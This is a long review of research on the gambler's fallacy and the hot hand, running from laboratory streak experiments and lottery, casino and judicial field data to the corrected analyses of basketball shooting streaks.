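Burns and Corpus, also in 2004, varied how random the source of a streak seemed. Their participants read about a streak of one outcome from a roulette wheel, a competitive car salesman or somebody's little sister shooting baskets. The less random the process seemed, the more likely people were to expect the streak to continue.

Rao and Hastie object that these stories also differ in what they imply about the underlying rate. Participants learned that each source had produced each outcome on 50 of 100 past occasions, but not whether that rate was fixed. A wheel's rate is presumably fixed, but the salesman and the sister were trying to improve, so a good run could mean that they had improved.

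In their own experiments, Rao and Hastie gave identical information about the bingo cage, an investment analyst whose portfolio rose or fell each quarter, and a company's share price. The table shows how the average stated chance of a repeat changed with streak length.

| What participants knew about the rate | Bingo cage | Analyst or share price |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Above 50% from three in a row, and rising | Above 50% from three in a row, and rising |
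| Fixed at one half | Below 50% at every length | Above 50% from four in a row, and rising |
| 25, 50 or 75%, equally likely | Above 50% from three in a row, and rising | Above 50% from three in a row, and rising |

When participants knew nothing about the rate, each extra outcome in the streak raised their estimate by about 5 points. Expecting a repeat here is sensible and not the hot-hand error, because the streak is evidence about the mix of red and blue in the cage. By a rule that goes back to Laplace, someone who starts out thinking every mix equally likely, and then sees seven reds and one blue, should put the chance of another red at (7 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 80 per cent.

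Knowing the rate changed people's answers about the cage more than their answers about the analyst or the share price. When the cage had a fixed rate of one half, 54 per cent of participants lowered their estimates as the streak grew, compared with 20 per cent when they had no information. Some later explained that the colours should balance. With the analyst and the share price, people acted as though "exactly half the time" allowed for good and bad spells. Rao and Hastie suspect that they took it as an average over, say, periods of effort and slacking, which a cage of balls does not have.

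People may expect extra streakiness from a human. When the three possible rates were equally likely, estimates for the analyst were about 10 points too high after a streak of four or more. But the difference between these estimates and those for the other two sources was not quite significant, and it disappeared when people chose an outcome instead of stating a chance. Uncertainty about the rate therefore explains more of the difference between wheels and people than human agency does.

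### Short streaks and long ones

In Rabin and Vayanos's model and in Dorst's, people expect a short streak to end and a long one to continue. Rao and Hastie's choice experiments partly fit this. After two in a row, only 30 to 35 per cent of people predicted a repeat. When the rate was unknown, a majority predicted one after four in a row for the analyst and the share price, and after five for the cage. When people knew that the cage was half red, this shift did not occur within the seven outcomes that the experiment allowed. Rao and Hastie also cite a few older reports in which the expectation of a repeat first falls and then rises, especially with streaks longer than ten.

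Doubt about whether the device is fair can account for the rise. Suppose someone thinks that one coin in a thousand has two heads. After five heads, the chance that this is such a coin is only 3 per cent, but after ten it is 51 per cent, and the chance of another head is about 75 per cent. This doubt never makes tails more likely than heads, so it cannot explain the dip.

In *Streak Biases in Decision Making*, Altmann and Burns propose that memory explains the whole curve. They had 71 students predict 150 flips of a simulated coin, which landed heads 75 per cent of the time for some students and 60 per cent for others. After a single head, the students predicted heads more often than usual. As the streak grew, this excess first shrank and then increased.

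In their model, a person in the middle of a streak sometimes tries to recall earlier ones. If a longer streak comes to mind, the person expects the current one to continue. If the remembered streak was no longer than the current one, the person expects the current one to end. If nothing comes to mind, the person concludes that the streak is unusual, that something has changed, and that the streak will go on. Long streaks are rare, so people more often fail to recall an earlier one as the current streak lengthens.

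Altmann and Burns fitted the model to the 75 per cent coin and had to change only one number to fit the other coin. That is encouraging, though they describe the data as noisy. To get the students thinking about causes, they had also told them that a bug in the program might make one flip influence the next, a hint that roulette players don't get.

People's expectations depend on how they learn of a streak as well as on its length. *Mislearning from Censored Data* (2018) cites a 2010 study by Barron and Leider in which people who experienced a streak one outcome at a time showed a stronger gambler's fallacy than people who learned the whole sequence at once. Gamblers at a table also see outcomes one at a time, so a questionnaire that shows the whole sequence at once may understate how strongly they expect a streak to end.

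### Lucky guessers

Ayton and Fischer's students had no way of knowing how good their guesses would be, and some had read that they could learn to beat the wheel. Neither excuse applied in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events* (Roberts, Hastie and Todorov, 2025), which reports five experiments with more than 12,000 people. About 8,000 predicted five tosses of a fair coin, and the rest tossed coins without predicting. In two experiments the participants tossed a real American quarter, and in the other three they clicked on a virtual one.

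Fair tosses give people good or bad luck at random. In a group of 1,000, about 31 will guess all five tosses correctly and another 31 none. The researchers could therefore study every degree of luck without deceiving anybody. They then asked each person how many of the next 20 tosses they would predict correctly. The right answer is ten for everybody. Someone who believes luck evens out should say fewer than ten after a good run and more after a bad one.

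People did the opposite, with each correct guess raising the number they expected by 0.67 to 1.2, depending on the experiment. The increase was nearly linear from the unluckiest people to the luckiest. It remained when Roberts and colleagues controlled for how many correct guesses a person had just made in a row, so it was not a response to streaks.

A person who had no idea of their chances and applied Laplace's rule would add 2.9 to their predicted score out of 20 for each success in five guesses, or 1.7 for each success in ten. The participants gave their record less weight than that, but with a fair coin they should have given it none. Real coins tend slightly to land on the side they started on, but a guesser who exploited this on every toss could still expect only about 10.2 right out of 20.

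Bad luck affected expectations more than good luck did. The luckiest people expected only a little over ten, while the unluckiest expected a number further below ten. The gap was wider with virtual coins, perhaps because unlucky people suspected the program. Participants with extreme results were more likely to say that the outcomes were determined in advance, but only when the coin was virtual. Luck affected expectations with both kinds of coin, so suspicion cannot be the main cause.

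Three of the experiments let people bet on their next five guesses. They could take 25 cents for certain, or 50 cents if they got at least one right, and the prize doubled with each further correct guess required, up to 8 dollars for all five. The best choice is 2 dollars for at least three right, which is worth a dollar on average. Each earlier success raised the target that people chose by 0.10 to 0.17 of a guess, so five earlier successes instead of none raised it by between half a guess and one guess. The shift is small, and another experiment found none when it used a cruder bet, a choice between a sure dollar and playing again.

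Knowledge of probability did little to help. In three of the experiments, participants answered four questions about probability. Those who scored higher thought they were less able to predict coin tosses, but luck swayed that opinion just as much. In two experiments, luck had somewhat less effect on their forecasts for the next 20 tosses, but the forecasts still rose by 0.51 to 0.62 for each success. Luck affected their bets as much as anyone's. Paying people for correct guesses made no difference either.

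Roberts and colleagues think that people notice chance matches between what they do and what happens. In support of this, luck had more influence on people who changed their guess at least once than on those who called the same side every time. Successful guessers also gave more credit to skill. In one experiment, participants wrote advice on how to predict coin tosses, and those who had guessed well were more confident that their advice would help someone else.

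But people can expect a streak to continue even when they aren't guessing. In the last experiment, some people tossed a virtual coin and earned money for heads. Each extra head they had seen in five tosses raised the number they expected in the next 20 by 0.87. They expected the coin itself to carry on, which is a problem for the idea that people expect luck to continue and coins to reverse. The people who made predictions showed the usual gambler's fallacy from one toss to the next.

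The two results may differ because people tend to expect the next toss to balance the earlier ones, but expect the earlier pattern to continue when asked about 20 tosses. Bradley's estimates may have leaned towards the hot hand for the same reason.

### Choosing one's own ticket

In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer used the term "illusion of control" for people's tendency to expect more personal success in matters of chance than the odds justify. In her best-known experiment, some people picked their own lottery ticket and others received one at random. When she offered to buy the tickets back, those who had picked theirs were twice as likely to refuse, and they asked for $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for the others. Langer thought that competition, familiarity and active involvement could produce the same illusion.

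A price measures belief only indirectly. Someone may ask more for a ticket they picked because selling the winner would be so annoying, even if they don't think it is any likelier to win. Roberts and colleagues point out that none of Langer's measures recorded what people thought their chances of winning were. They add that experiments on the illusion have often used deception and small samples, and that their results have been hard to replicate.

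In 2021, Klusowski, Small and Simmons reported finding no effect of choice in 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. In the final experiment, a dollar was in one of three boxes, and people stated the chance that each box held it. About a quarter gave uneven chances, but people who had chosen a box did so less often than those who had not.

Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, repeated this with 3,064 people. Among those who had chosen their box, 22.0 per cent gave uneven estimates, compared with 22.2 per cent of those who had received one at random and 20.7 per cent of those who answered before they had a box. By their analysis, the data were 50 times more likely if choosing a box rather than receiving one at random made no difference than if it did.

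They then found another source of the uneven estimates in passive superstition, the belief that forces such as fate or the stars decide events whatever a person does. Participants rated their agreement with eleven statements, such as "Your birthday affects your destiny." Each extra point on the scale multiplied the odds of an uneven estimate by 1.09, so a score ten points higher more than doubled them. People with the most serious gambling problems also gave uneven estimates more often than non-gamblers, while recreational gamblers did so less often.

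These correlations come from a single sitting and cannot show that superstition causes the misjudgment. Superstition and choice may also interact. Superstitious people rated their own box more highly, and the evidence for this was strongest among those who had picked it. Perhaps choosing a number lets people apply their superstitions.

The evidence against control as an explanation is strong only for a single, quick choice. In the drug study, recreational gamblers played a repeated game and rated their chances of winning much higher when they chose the playing icon themselves than when a computer chose it. Monson and colleagues concede that their own task involved participants very little. However, Roberts and colleagues let some participants choose between two virtual coins before each toss, and these participants were no more sensitive to their luck than those who had only one coin.

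### A world where good things cluster

The psychologist Andreas Wilke and his collaborators think that the expectation of streaks is much older than casinos. Fruit, game and water tend to occur in patches, so a forager does well to keep looking near a recent find and to move on after finding nothing. As The New York Times (2014) summarised the argument, our ancestors became sensitive to such runs, and we cannot shake off the instinct even when the pattern is random.

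Wilke and the anthropologist Clark Barrett tested this with a computer game in which players looked for fruit trees, parking spaces and the like, and decided in each of 100 rounds whether to stay or move. The computer placed everything at random. According to Science News' *In the Zone*, the players were 32 students in Los Angeles and 32 Shuar, who hunt and forage in the Amazon. The Shuar expected streaks, as the Americans did, which suggests that the expectation doesn't come from watching basketball or playing slot machines.

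Expecting streaks to continue can cost people money. In *Expectations of clumpy resources influence predictions of sequential events*, Scheibehenne, Todd and Wilke let people choose which sequences to predict. Most preferred purely random sequences to moderately alternating ones, although they could have beaten chance on the alternating ones by betting on a change. Feedback did not eliminate this preference. Most behaved as if following a simple rule, repeating a guess that had succeeded and changing one that had failed, which works when outcomes come in streaks.

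*Hot hand bias in rhesus monkeys* extends the claim to another species. Three monkeys playing a gambling game did better when the researchers clustered the rewards than when they dispersed them. If monkeys and people share the bias, they may have inherited it from a common ancestor. Studies of children also support the claim. Rao and Hastie report that very young children usually expect streaks to continue, and that the gambler's fallacy appears in primary school and peaks among college students. Adults are also quicker to predict a repeat than a reversal, and they predict repeats more often under time pressure.

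Three monkeys is a very small sample, however, and repeating a choice that was just rewarded is one of the easiest things for an animal to learn. The human groups could also have learned to expect streaks from experience rather than inheriting the expectation, since students looking for parking spaces and Shuar hunters both live among things that cluster.

Foraging does not always favour staying, either. Altmann and Burns give the example of a rat in a maze, which tends to avoid the place where it last found food, presumably because a foraging animal has usually emptied it. Whether a forager should expect more food in the same patch depends on how fast the patch runs out compared with how far it extends. An argument from foraging can therefore justify expecting a streak to end or to go on, unless whoever makes it specifies in advance which kind of patch a person has in mind.

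Rao and Hastie similarly object to every explanation from experience, including Ayton and Fischer's, because nobody knows beforehand which memories people will draw on when they look at a new sequence. Many things outside the laboratory run out or alternate, yet the expectation of reversal is strongest for coins, wheels and bingo cages. The clustering hypothesis plausibly explains why people start out expecting repeats, but it doesn't by itself explain why they stop expecting them once they know that the device is fair.

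## What bets and decisions show when money is at stake

In most laboratory experiments on streaks, a wrong answer cost the participant a few cents at most. Gamblers stake their own money, often week after week, and an asylum judge's mistake can send someone back to a dangerous country. The errors persist in these settings, which suggests that they don't come only from carelessness or lack of practice. Their size varies a great deal, though, and it is often hard to tell what the gambler or judge believed.

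### Roulette on security video

A large casino in Reno, Nevada, gave the researchers Rachel Croson and James Sundali security tapes covering 18 hours of play at one roulette table in July 1998. The overhead camera recorded bets and hands but not faces. Each player's chips had their own colour, so an assistant could follow 139 players. In *The Roulette Wheel*, a teaching case based on the data, Pfeifer (2008) counts 904 spins and 22,527 bets on single numbers.

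After a colour had come up five times in a row, more than 65 per cent of players bet against it. This figure rests on few spins. On a wheel with 38 pockets, two of them zeros, only about 23 of 904 spins would be expected to come straight after exactly five reds or five blacks. Everyone at the table also saw the same streaks, and players may have copied one another. Betting against the streak cost them nothing extra, because the house edge was 5.26 per cent on nearly every bet.

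Players differed in how they bet on single numbers. For each player, Croson and Sundali calculated how much more often than expected each number had come up since that player sat down. About half of the players tended to avoid numbers that had come up too often, and the other half tended to back them. The analysis allowed for favourite numbers and for repeat bets made by default, which happen because the dealer leaves a winning chip where it lies and many players think it unlucky to move it.

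Of the 94 players who both won and lost on the tapes, 62 bet on more numbers after a win than after a loss, as they would if they believed they had a hot hand. The other 32 did the reverse, as they would if they believed each win used up some of their luck. But a winning bet on a single number pays 35 to 1, so winners had more chips to spread around and may have felt freer to risk money they had just won. The tapes showed where players put chips but not how many, so some of the 62 may only have spread the same stake over more numbers.

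Croson and Sundali could classify 89 players by both their choice of numbers and their response to winning. Almost half avoided recent numbers and bet more widely after a win. The researchers suggest that these players credited their wins to skill, including skill at spotting which numbers were due, while players who relied on luck followed recent numbers and cut back after winning. The researchers had no measure of personality to test this explanation.

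Other casino records show the same variety. In a 1985 study of 47 blackjack players, 14 raised their bets after winning, 11 raised them after losing, and the rest did neither consistently. Sundali, Safford and Croson (2012), in *The impact of near-miss events on betting behavior*, found that some casino players of rapid roulette avoided numbers that had almost won on the previous spin, while others sought them out. Averaging over all of a casino's players can therefore hide two groups making opposite mistakes.

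### A number that has just won

In Maryland's daily numbers game, players bet on which of a thousand three-digit numbers will win. *The "Gambler's Fallacy" in Lottery Play* (Clotfelter and Cook, 1991) found that the money bet on a number fell sharply right after it won and took several months to recover. *Predicting Lotto Numbers* (Suetens, Galbo-Jørgensen and Tyran, 2015) put the fall at 36 per cent.

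Maryland paid a fixed prize, so players who avoided the last winning number lost nothing, because every number had the same chance of the same prize. The totals also do not show who stopped betting on that number. Everyone who had bet on it had just won, and some may have stopped playing for a while, with no opinion about the next draw. If 36 in every 100 did so, the totals would look the same. The slow recovery fits either explanation, since players may have been forgetting the draw or gradually returning to the game.

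In 1994 Dek Terrell studied a three-digit game in which the winners shared a pool of money. The gambler's fallacy costs players money in such a game, because a number that few people choose pays each winner more. Suetens and colleagues report that bets on the last winning number fall by 18 per cent.

Suppose such a game pays out half of all the money staked, and the last winning number attracts only 82 per cent of the average amount. A dollar bet on a number with the average amount staked returns 50 cents on average, while a dollar on the last winner returns 0.5/0.82, or about 61 cents. Both bets lose money on average, but the last winner is one of the best numbers in the game, and someone who avoids it because it has just won gives up about 11 cents on the dollar.

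The fall was half as large when the fallacy cost money, which suggests that players respond to the cost, but not enough to cancel the error. The comparison is loose, because the two games had different players and winners who quit could have contributed to both figures. The fall could also be smaller without anyone thinking more clearly about chance, if a few shrewd players bet on neglected numbers for the larger payout while everyone else kept avoiding them.

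### Danish players, week by week

Suetens and colleagues could tell whether a player had switched numbers or stopped playing, because Danish law requires online gamblers to identify themselves. Their records cover 28 weeks of the national lotto in 2005, when seven balls were drawn from 36 on state television every Saturday. They studied the 25,807 players of a version in which a player picks between 8 and 31 numbers and the lottery agency combines them into tickets. They chose this version because its players seem to be choosing numbers rather than patterns on a grid.

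Of the 17,318 people who played at least two weeks in a row, 9,094 never changed their bets. Those who did change them were about 2 per cent less likely to pick a number that had come up the week before, and they put about 3 per cent less money on it. The reduction was roughly a tenth of a krone per number, or a little over one euro cent. The draws did not affect whether people played, so the drop came from players switching numbers.

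It is about a tenth the size of the American falls, partly because the games differ. In a three-digit game, the last number drawn is also the last number that won somebody money. In the lotto, a number pays only as part of a winning combination, so players have less reason to notice it.

Players also followed numbers that kept coming up. They bet about 1 per cent more on a number from last week's draw for each time it had also appeared in the five weeks before that. The researchers estimate that players who changed their bets put less money on a number from last week's draw than on a comparable number that missed it, unless the drawn number had also come up in at least three of the previous five weeks. Rabin and Vayanos predicted this switch from expecting reversal to expecting continuation.

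The evidence for the second half of that switch is weaker than the size of the data suggests. By chance, a number should reach that point only about ten times in half a year. The margins of error account for each player making similar choices from week to week, but not for thousands of players reacting to the same few draws. The switch should also depend on players being unsure of the true probability, and a draw from an urn on live television gives them little reason to be.

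Rabin and Vayanos's theory implies that the same people should make both errors. Among the 7,323 players whom Suetens and colleagues could analyse individually, 27 per cent both avoided last week's numbers and favoured numbers on a run, compared with the 25 per cent expected if everyone chose at random. The share was 55 per cent among the 129 players whose reactions to both last week's numbers and runs were statistically significant. However, chance alone would make about 73 of the 7,323 look significant on both, so more than half of the 129 may be in that group by chance.

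The effects were strongest among people who played often and bet heavily, while infrequent or light players tended to pick last week's numbers instead of avoiding them. This is probably partly because people who think they can predict the lotto have more reason to keep playing. The avoidance of last week's numbers came from men, who made up 82 per cent of the players of this version.

### Lotteries that go the other way

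Kong, Granic and colleagues (2020), in *Judgment Error in Lottery Play*, compared two Asian lotteries with fixed prizes. In a Chinese game, one three-digit number wins each day. The operator publishes only total sales and the winning bets, so the researchers could measure a number's popularity only on days when it won. They looked for repeat winners in 4,466 draws between 2005 and 2017. A number that won again the next day was almost 30 per cent less popular than usual. One that won again after ten days was still 10 per cent less popular, and popularity recovered after about 60 days.

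The 30 per cent figure is an estimate from a curve, because a particular number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning again the next day and 4,466 draws should contain only four or five such repeats. The evidence for the dip over the first few weeks is stronger, since numbers that won again within three weeks were significantly less popular than the same numbers when they won after a longer gap.

Sales in a four-digit lottery in south-east Asia followed the opposite pattern. The lottery draws 23 winning numbers at a time, three times a week, and Kong and colleagues studied sales of all 10,000 numbers over 156 draws. Sales of a winning number rose by about 40 per cent straight after the draw and returned to normal after about 25 draws. So people do not always expect reversals from balls and machines, although Ayton and Fischer's account of inanimate processes suggests they would.

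Kong and colleagues think that the number of prizes matters. With one winning number in a thousand, players almost never see a number repeat, so nothing contradicts their feeling that a past winner won't come up again. When there are 23 winners, about one draw in twenty repeats a number from the previous draw, and players may start to look for repeats.

In an online test of this idea, 210 people guessed a number from zero to nine in 40 simulated draws. When one number won each time, participants bet on the last winner 4.3 percentage points less often than the 10 per cent expected from blind guessing. When two or three numbers won, they neither avoided nor favoured past winners to a significant degree. More prizes thus removed the gambler's fallacy on average, but produced nothing like the 40 per cent rise in the real lottery. The two lotteries also differed in country, number of digits and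 frequency of draws, any of which could explain the remaining difference.

### Shops that sold a winning ticket

In 2008 the economists Jonathan Guryan and Melissa Kearney reported that Texas shops which had sold a winning lottery ticket went on to sell substantially more tickets for up to 40 weeks. Where someone buys a ticket doesn't change its chance of winning, so buyers seem to have believed that a shop can have a hot hand.

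Guryan and Kearney found that customers flocked to lottery shops as soon as the shops had sold a single winning ticket. Benjamin (2018) points out in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* that this result is awkward for the theory that the gambler's fallacy and the belief in hot streaks have one source. That theory predicts that people expect a streak to continue only after several events. Guryan and Kearney suggested that lottery players may have been strongly inclined to believe in lucky shops from the start.

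Sales figures can't establish that buyers hold that belief. News of a jackpot reminds people nearby that the lottery exists, and someone who wants a ticket anyway loses little by buying it at the shop in the news. A rise that lasts 40 weeks may also reflect habit, since people who first came after the win may keep coming without thinking about luck. Guryan and Kearney (2009), in *Is Lottery Gambling Addictive?*, test for habit by treating the sale of a winning ticket as a sudden, random boost to local gambling and asking whether buying more at first in itself leads people to keep buying.

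The belief that a shop is lucky can also produce records that seem to support it, because it draws more buyers to that shop. A shop that sells twice as many tickets as its neighbour is twice as likely to sell the next winner, even though each ticket has the same chance of winning.

### Winners who keep winning

Juemin Xu and Nigel Harvey found something similar in online sports betting. Their 2014 study covered 565,915 bets that 776 gamblers placed in 2010. Gamblers were more likely to win their next bet after a win and to lose it after a loss. Popular Science's *Are ‘Lucky Streaks’ Real?* gives the chance of winning as 27 per cent after four losses in a row and 23 per cent after six.

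Xu and Harvey argued that gamblers created streaks through their choice of odds. A sports bettor can back a strong favourite, which wins often and pays little, or a long shot, which wins rarely and pays a lot. After a win, they argued, gamblers expected their luck to turn and moved to safer bets. After a loss, they expected a win and took longer odds. For example, a gambler might start with bets that win half the time, then choose a bet five percentage points safer after each win and five points riskier after each loss. The next bet would have a 70 per cent chance of winning after four wins, and a 30 per cent chance after four losses. The gambler's mistaken belief in reversals would therefore produce real streaks. These streaks would bring no expected profit, because at fair odds a bet with a 70 per cent chance earns only 43 cents per dollar staked when it wins.

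But the same figures could come from gamblers who never change their behaviour. Suppose one person always takes bets with a 70 per cent chance of winning, another always takes bets with a 30 per cent chance, and both bet equally often. Half of their combined bets win. But nearly all the streaks of four wins belong to the cautious bettor, so the next bet after such a streak wins 69 per cent of the time. After four losses, the next bet wins only 31 per cent of the time. The average bet would seem safer as winning streaks lengthen, because fewer of the longer streaks belong to the person betting on long shots.

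To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher has to compare each gambler's odds after a win with the same gambler's odds after a loss. Averaging over everyone who has reached a given streak cannot separate the explanations, because the group changes as the streak gets longer.

Even if gamblers do shift to longer odds after losing, they may not believe that a win is due. Popular Science mentions that they may want to make up their losses, and a person who is 70 dollars down with 10 dollars left can recover only by backing a long shot. Experienced online poker players seem to do something similar. In one set of records, players who had lost more than 1,000 dollars in a single hand played the next hand more aggressively and bet on weaker cards, while wins of the same size made them more careful. The gamblers in Xu and Harvey's data also bet less money after each loss, which would be odd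 if they thought that a win was due.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

In 2016 the economists Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied American asylum judges, bank loan officers and baseball umpires, all of whom decide one case after another and have no losses to chase. In all three groups, a decision one way made the opposite decision slightly more likely in the next case.

| Decision maker | Effect of the previous decision |
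|---|---|
| Asylum judge | Up to 3.3 per cent more likely to refuse after granting the previous claim |
| Loan officer | 23 percentage points more likely to refuse after accepting the previous application |
| Umpire | 0.9 points more likely to call a ball after one strike, 2.1 points after two |

The judges' figure comes from Benjamin's review and the other two from Behavioral Scientist's *Does the Gambler's Fallacy Appear in Real-World, High-Stakes Decision Making?* When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire is supposed to call a strike if the pitch passes through a set zone over the plate and a ball if it misses. Cameras record where each pitch crossed, so the researchers could compare calls on pitches in the same place. Nobody can measure the right answer to an asylum claim that way, so the argument about judges rests on the finding that strong and weak claims did not tend to alternate once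 the researchers had accounted for the known features of the cases.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a judge who has just granted a claim expects the next one to be weaker, before reading it. Even a slight expectation can change the outcome of a close case. Suppose half of all claims deserve to succeed, and the evidence in one of them favours the applicant by 1.1 to 1. A judge who starts with a 50 per cent belief that the claim is valid ends at 52 per cent and grants it. If the judge starts at 45 per cent because the last claim succeeded, the same evidence raises the belief to only 47 per cent, and the applicant loses.

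A judge who thinks only so many claims should succeed would also tend to refuse a claim after granting one. But a quota depends on the running total, so the latest decision should matter no more than earlier ones. Chen and colleagues compared decisions that followed the same number of approvals in the last five cases, and the latest decision still made a difference. Umpires also have no quota for strikes. The researchers thought the gambler's fallacy fitted the results better than learning about the general standard of cases or a wish to treat both sides fairly.

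They could not rule out a contrast effect, in which the previous case changes how the present one looks. An ordinary claim may seem thin after a harrowing and well-documented one, just as a grey square looks darker on a white page. The judge would then be misjudging the present case without any expectation about the order of cases, though the applicant is harmed either way.

The pattern was weaker among experienced decision makers and when people had stronger incentives to be accurate, so experience and stakes seem to help professionals, unlike the Danish gamblers. This is probably because an umpire can find out that a call was wrong, while no lotto result can show a player that avoiding last week's numbers was pointless.

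Professional tennis players also switch too often. Benjamin describes a 2016 study of half a million serves, in which servers changed direction more often than they would have with independent choices. This makes their serves easier to predict and gives the opponent a small advantage. People make a similar error when they invent random sequences in the laboratory, but these players had practised for years and had prize money to lose.

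Experience could even make such an error worse. *Mislearning from Censored Data* describes managers who interview candidates one at a time and stop when they find a good one, so they see runs of poor candidates but never runs of good ones. If they also commit the gambler's fallacy, they expect a good candidate after a poor one and are surprised by a second poor one, so they conclude that the pool is worse than it is. They lower their standards and pass their pessimism on to the next manager, who stops searching even sooner. This is a mathematical result that assumes managers make the error, so it doesn't show whether real ones do.

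### From bets to beliefs

The Reno tapes don't show whether a player who backed red after five blacks thought red had become more likely. Shared-prize lotteries come closer to measuring belief because a player's choice of numbers can cost them money, but only if players realise that unpopular numbers pay more. Suetens and colleagues did not know whether their players looked at past draws.

Roberts and colleagues object that gambling records mix up success with reward, since someone who has just guessed right has also just received money. They could separate the two in their coin-tossing experiments by paying only some people for correct guesses, which casinos don't do.

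Surveys measure belief directly, but respondents have nothing at stake. In a 2009 survey that Benjamin describes, a representative sample of Germans estimated the chance of heads after the tosses TTTHTHHH. Sixty per cent correctly said one half, 21 per cent gave a lower figure, and 9 per cent gave a higher one. If they all had to bet according to their answers, and those who favoured neither side split evenly, about 56 per cent would bet on tails. More than 65 per cent of the Reno players bet against a run of five. The longer run might explain the difference, or gamblers might be more likely than other people to believe that a run is due to end, or some players might bet against their better judgment.

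One field study did record people's beliefs about something that mattered to them. *Mislearning from Censored Data* cites a 2018 study by Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa, who found that the longer individual job seekers had been out of work, the more likely they thought they were to find a job soon. The researchers' estimates suggested that their chances stayed about the same. This growing optimism fits the belief that a success is due. But job seekers, unlike roulette players, can't know that their chances are constant, and some may have had other reasons for hope, such as an application they had just sent.

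Croson and Sundali wanted to ask gamblers for their beliefs and then watch them bet, but the casino that supplied the tapes did not let them contact the players.

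## Whether basketball players really have a hot hand

A roulette player is wrong to expect a streak to continue, because the odds on a wheel do not change. But a basketball player's chance of scoring can change from one minute to the next, so fans who expect a player on a run to score again might be right. For thirty years most psychologists and economists thought this belief in a "hot hand" was mistaken. Kahneman called it a "massive and widespread cognitive illusion" in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011). In *Is it a Fallacy to Believe in the Hot Hand*, Miller and Sanjurjo (2015) described basketball as the strongest evidence that people see streaks where there are none, since even expert players and coaches believed in the hot hand.

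### The 1985 study

For *The Hot Hand in Basketball* (1985), Thomas Gilovich, Robert Vallone and Amos Tversky asked 100 fans from Cornell and Stanford about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans thought he would make 61 per cent of his shots just after a hit and 42 per cent just after a miss. The fans also considered a player who makes 70 per cent of his free throws, the unguarded shots awarded after a foul. They expected him to make 74 per cent of second throws after making the first and 66 per cent after missing it.

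The game records did not support the fans' belief in a hot hand. In 48 home games, Philadelphia 76ers players were less accurate after several hits in a row. Free throws by nine Boston Celtics players over two seasons showed no sign of a hot hand either.

In a game, defenders and the choice of shot can hide a streak, so the researchers also ran a controlled test. Fourteen men and twelve women from Cornell's basketball teams took 100 unguarded shots each, except three men who took fewer. They shot from a distance at which they hit about half the time and moved to a new spot after every shot. They hit 49 per cent after three or more hits in a row and 45 per cent after three or more misses. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and the researchers concluded that shooting was "analogous to coin tossing".

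They also explained why the belief survives. Believing in the law of small numbers would lead people to mistake random sequences for streaky ones, and watching more basketball will not correct this mistake.

### A steady shooter should look worse after hits

Streak selection bias makes a steady player, one whose chance of a hit never changes, appear to shoot worse after hits than after misses. The test assumed that such a player would do equally well after both. Over 100 shots, a steady 50 per cent shooter averages about 46 per cent after three straight hits, just as a coin does after three heads, and about 54 per cent after three straight misses, so the expected gap is minus 8 points. The Cornell players' gap of plus 4 was therefore 12 points above what coin tossing would produce.

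Miller and Sanjurjo refined the calculation by using each player's own accuracy and number of shots. One woman never hit three in a row, which left 25 players. On average, they shot 3 percentage points better after hits than after misses before the correction and 13 points better after it, with a standard error, or typical chance error, of 4.7 points. Fifteen of the 25 shot better after hits before the correction, and 19 did after it. Five were significantly streaky at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce one or two.

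A gap of 13 percentage points is large. In the 2015–16 National Basketball Association (NBA) season, the best three-point shooter's success rate was 12 percentage points higher than the median shooter's.

Miller and Sanjurjo checked the result by shuffling each player's hits and misses into every possible order and calculating the gap each time. The shuffled records contain the same bias as the real one, so this test needs no correction, and it gave similar results. The gap was 5 percentage points when a streak meant two in a row and 10 when it meant four, though the 10-point gap was not quite statistically significant.

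They then corrected the other controlled studies they could find. The Olympic players in the table took a close copy of the Cornell test, and their raw gap was minus 2 points.

| Who was shooting | Shots per player | Corrected gap, after three hits minus after three misses |
|---|---|---|
| Olympic players | 40 | +18 points |
| Cornell players | 100 for most | +13 points |
| NBA players in the annual Three-Point Contest | 100 or more | +8 points |
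| Six former college players | 540 | +7 points |
| Eight Spanish semi-professionals | 900 or more | +4 points |

Miller and Sanjurjo also reversed a well-known 2003 result from the contest, in which players shoot unguarded against the clock. Jonathan Koehler and Caryn Conley had found no hot hand in four years of the contest, but Miller and Sanjurjo collected 28 years of results and found that 8 of 33 players were significantly streaky.

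All five gaps are positive, which is hard to attribute to luck, but they shrink as the records get longer. This may be a coincidence, since the players and settings differ. However, the largest gap comes from the shortest records and is due entirely to a correction of 20 points. The longest records need the least correction, and they suggest a smaller hot hand.

### One very streaky player

Ritzwoller and Romano (2021), in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy*, accept the correction but doubt that the experiments can establish much. They reran the shuffling tests on the Cornell records, allowing for the false alarms that 26 tests are likely to produce. Only one player, listed in the data as Shooter 109, was still consistently streaky. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18 and made 16 in a row.

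Gilovich and his colleagues noticed Shooter 109, but remarked that chance would produce about one significant result among 26 players. That is true of results that only just reach significance, but Shooter 109's record was streakier than all but about one in 10,000 shuffled versions of it. The chance that any of 26 steady players would produce a record so extreme is about 1 in 400.

Without him, most tests on the group as a whole are no longer significant, and Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the evidence against randomness is limited to this player. That slightly overstates the case, because the comparison Miller and Sanjurjo relied on, between shots after three hits and shots after three misses, is still significant. The corrected gap for the other 24 players averages about 11 percentage points.

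Ritzwoller and Romano are more convincing on sample size. They suppose that half of all players are steady, while the other half's accuracy rises by 3.8 percentage points after three hits and falls by 3.8 after three misses. They consider this a generous assumption because a streaky player's accuracy would then vary about as much as accuracy varies across the middle half of NBA players. The average gap between accuracy after three hits and after three misses would be 3.8 points, which is less than the standard error in the Cornell study. By their formula, a test of that size would detect the effect only about one time in four. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would need about 17,000 shots, nearly seven times as many as the Cornell players took.

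If the true gap were that small, the Cornell study could have found a significant one only by overestimating it, since the measured gap would have to be about 8 points or more. The 13-point estimate may therefore be considerably too high. Ritzwoller and Romano conclude that the experiments cannot show whether the typical hot hand is large or small. They cite a similar problem in baseball, where tests had little chance of detecting hitting streaks.

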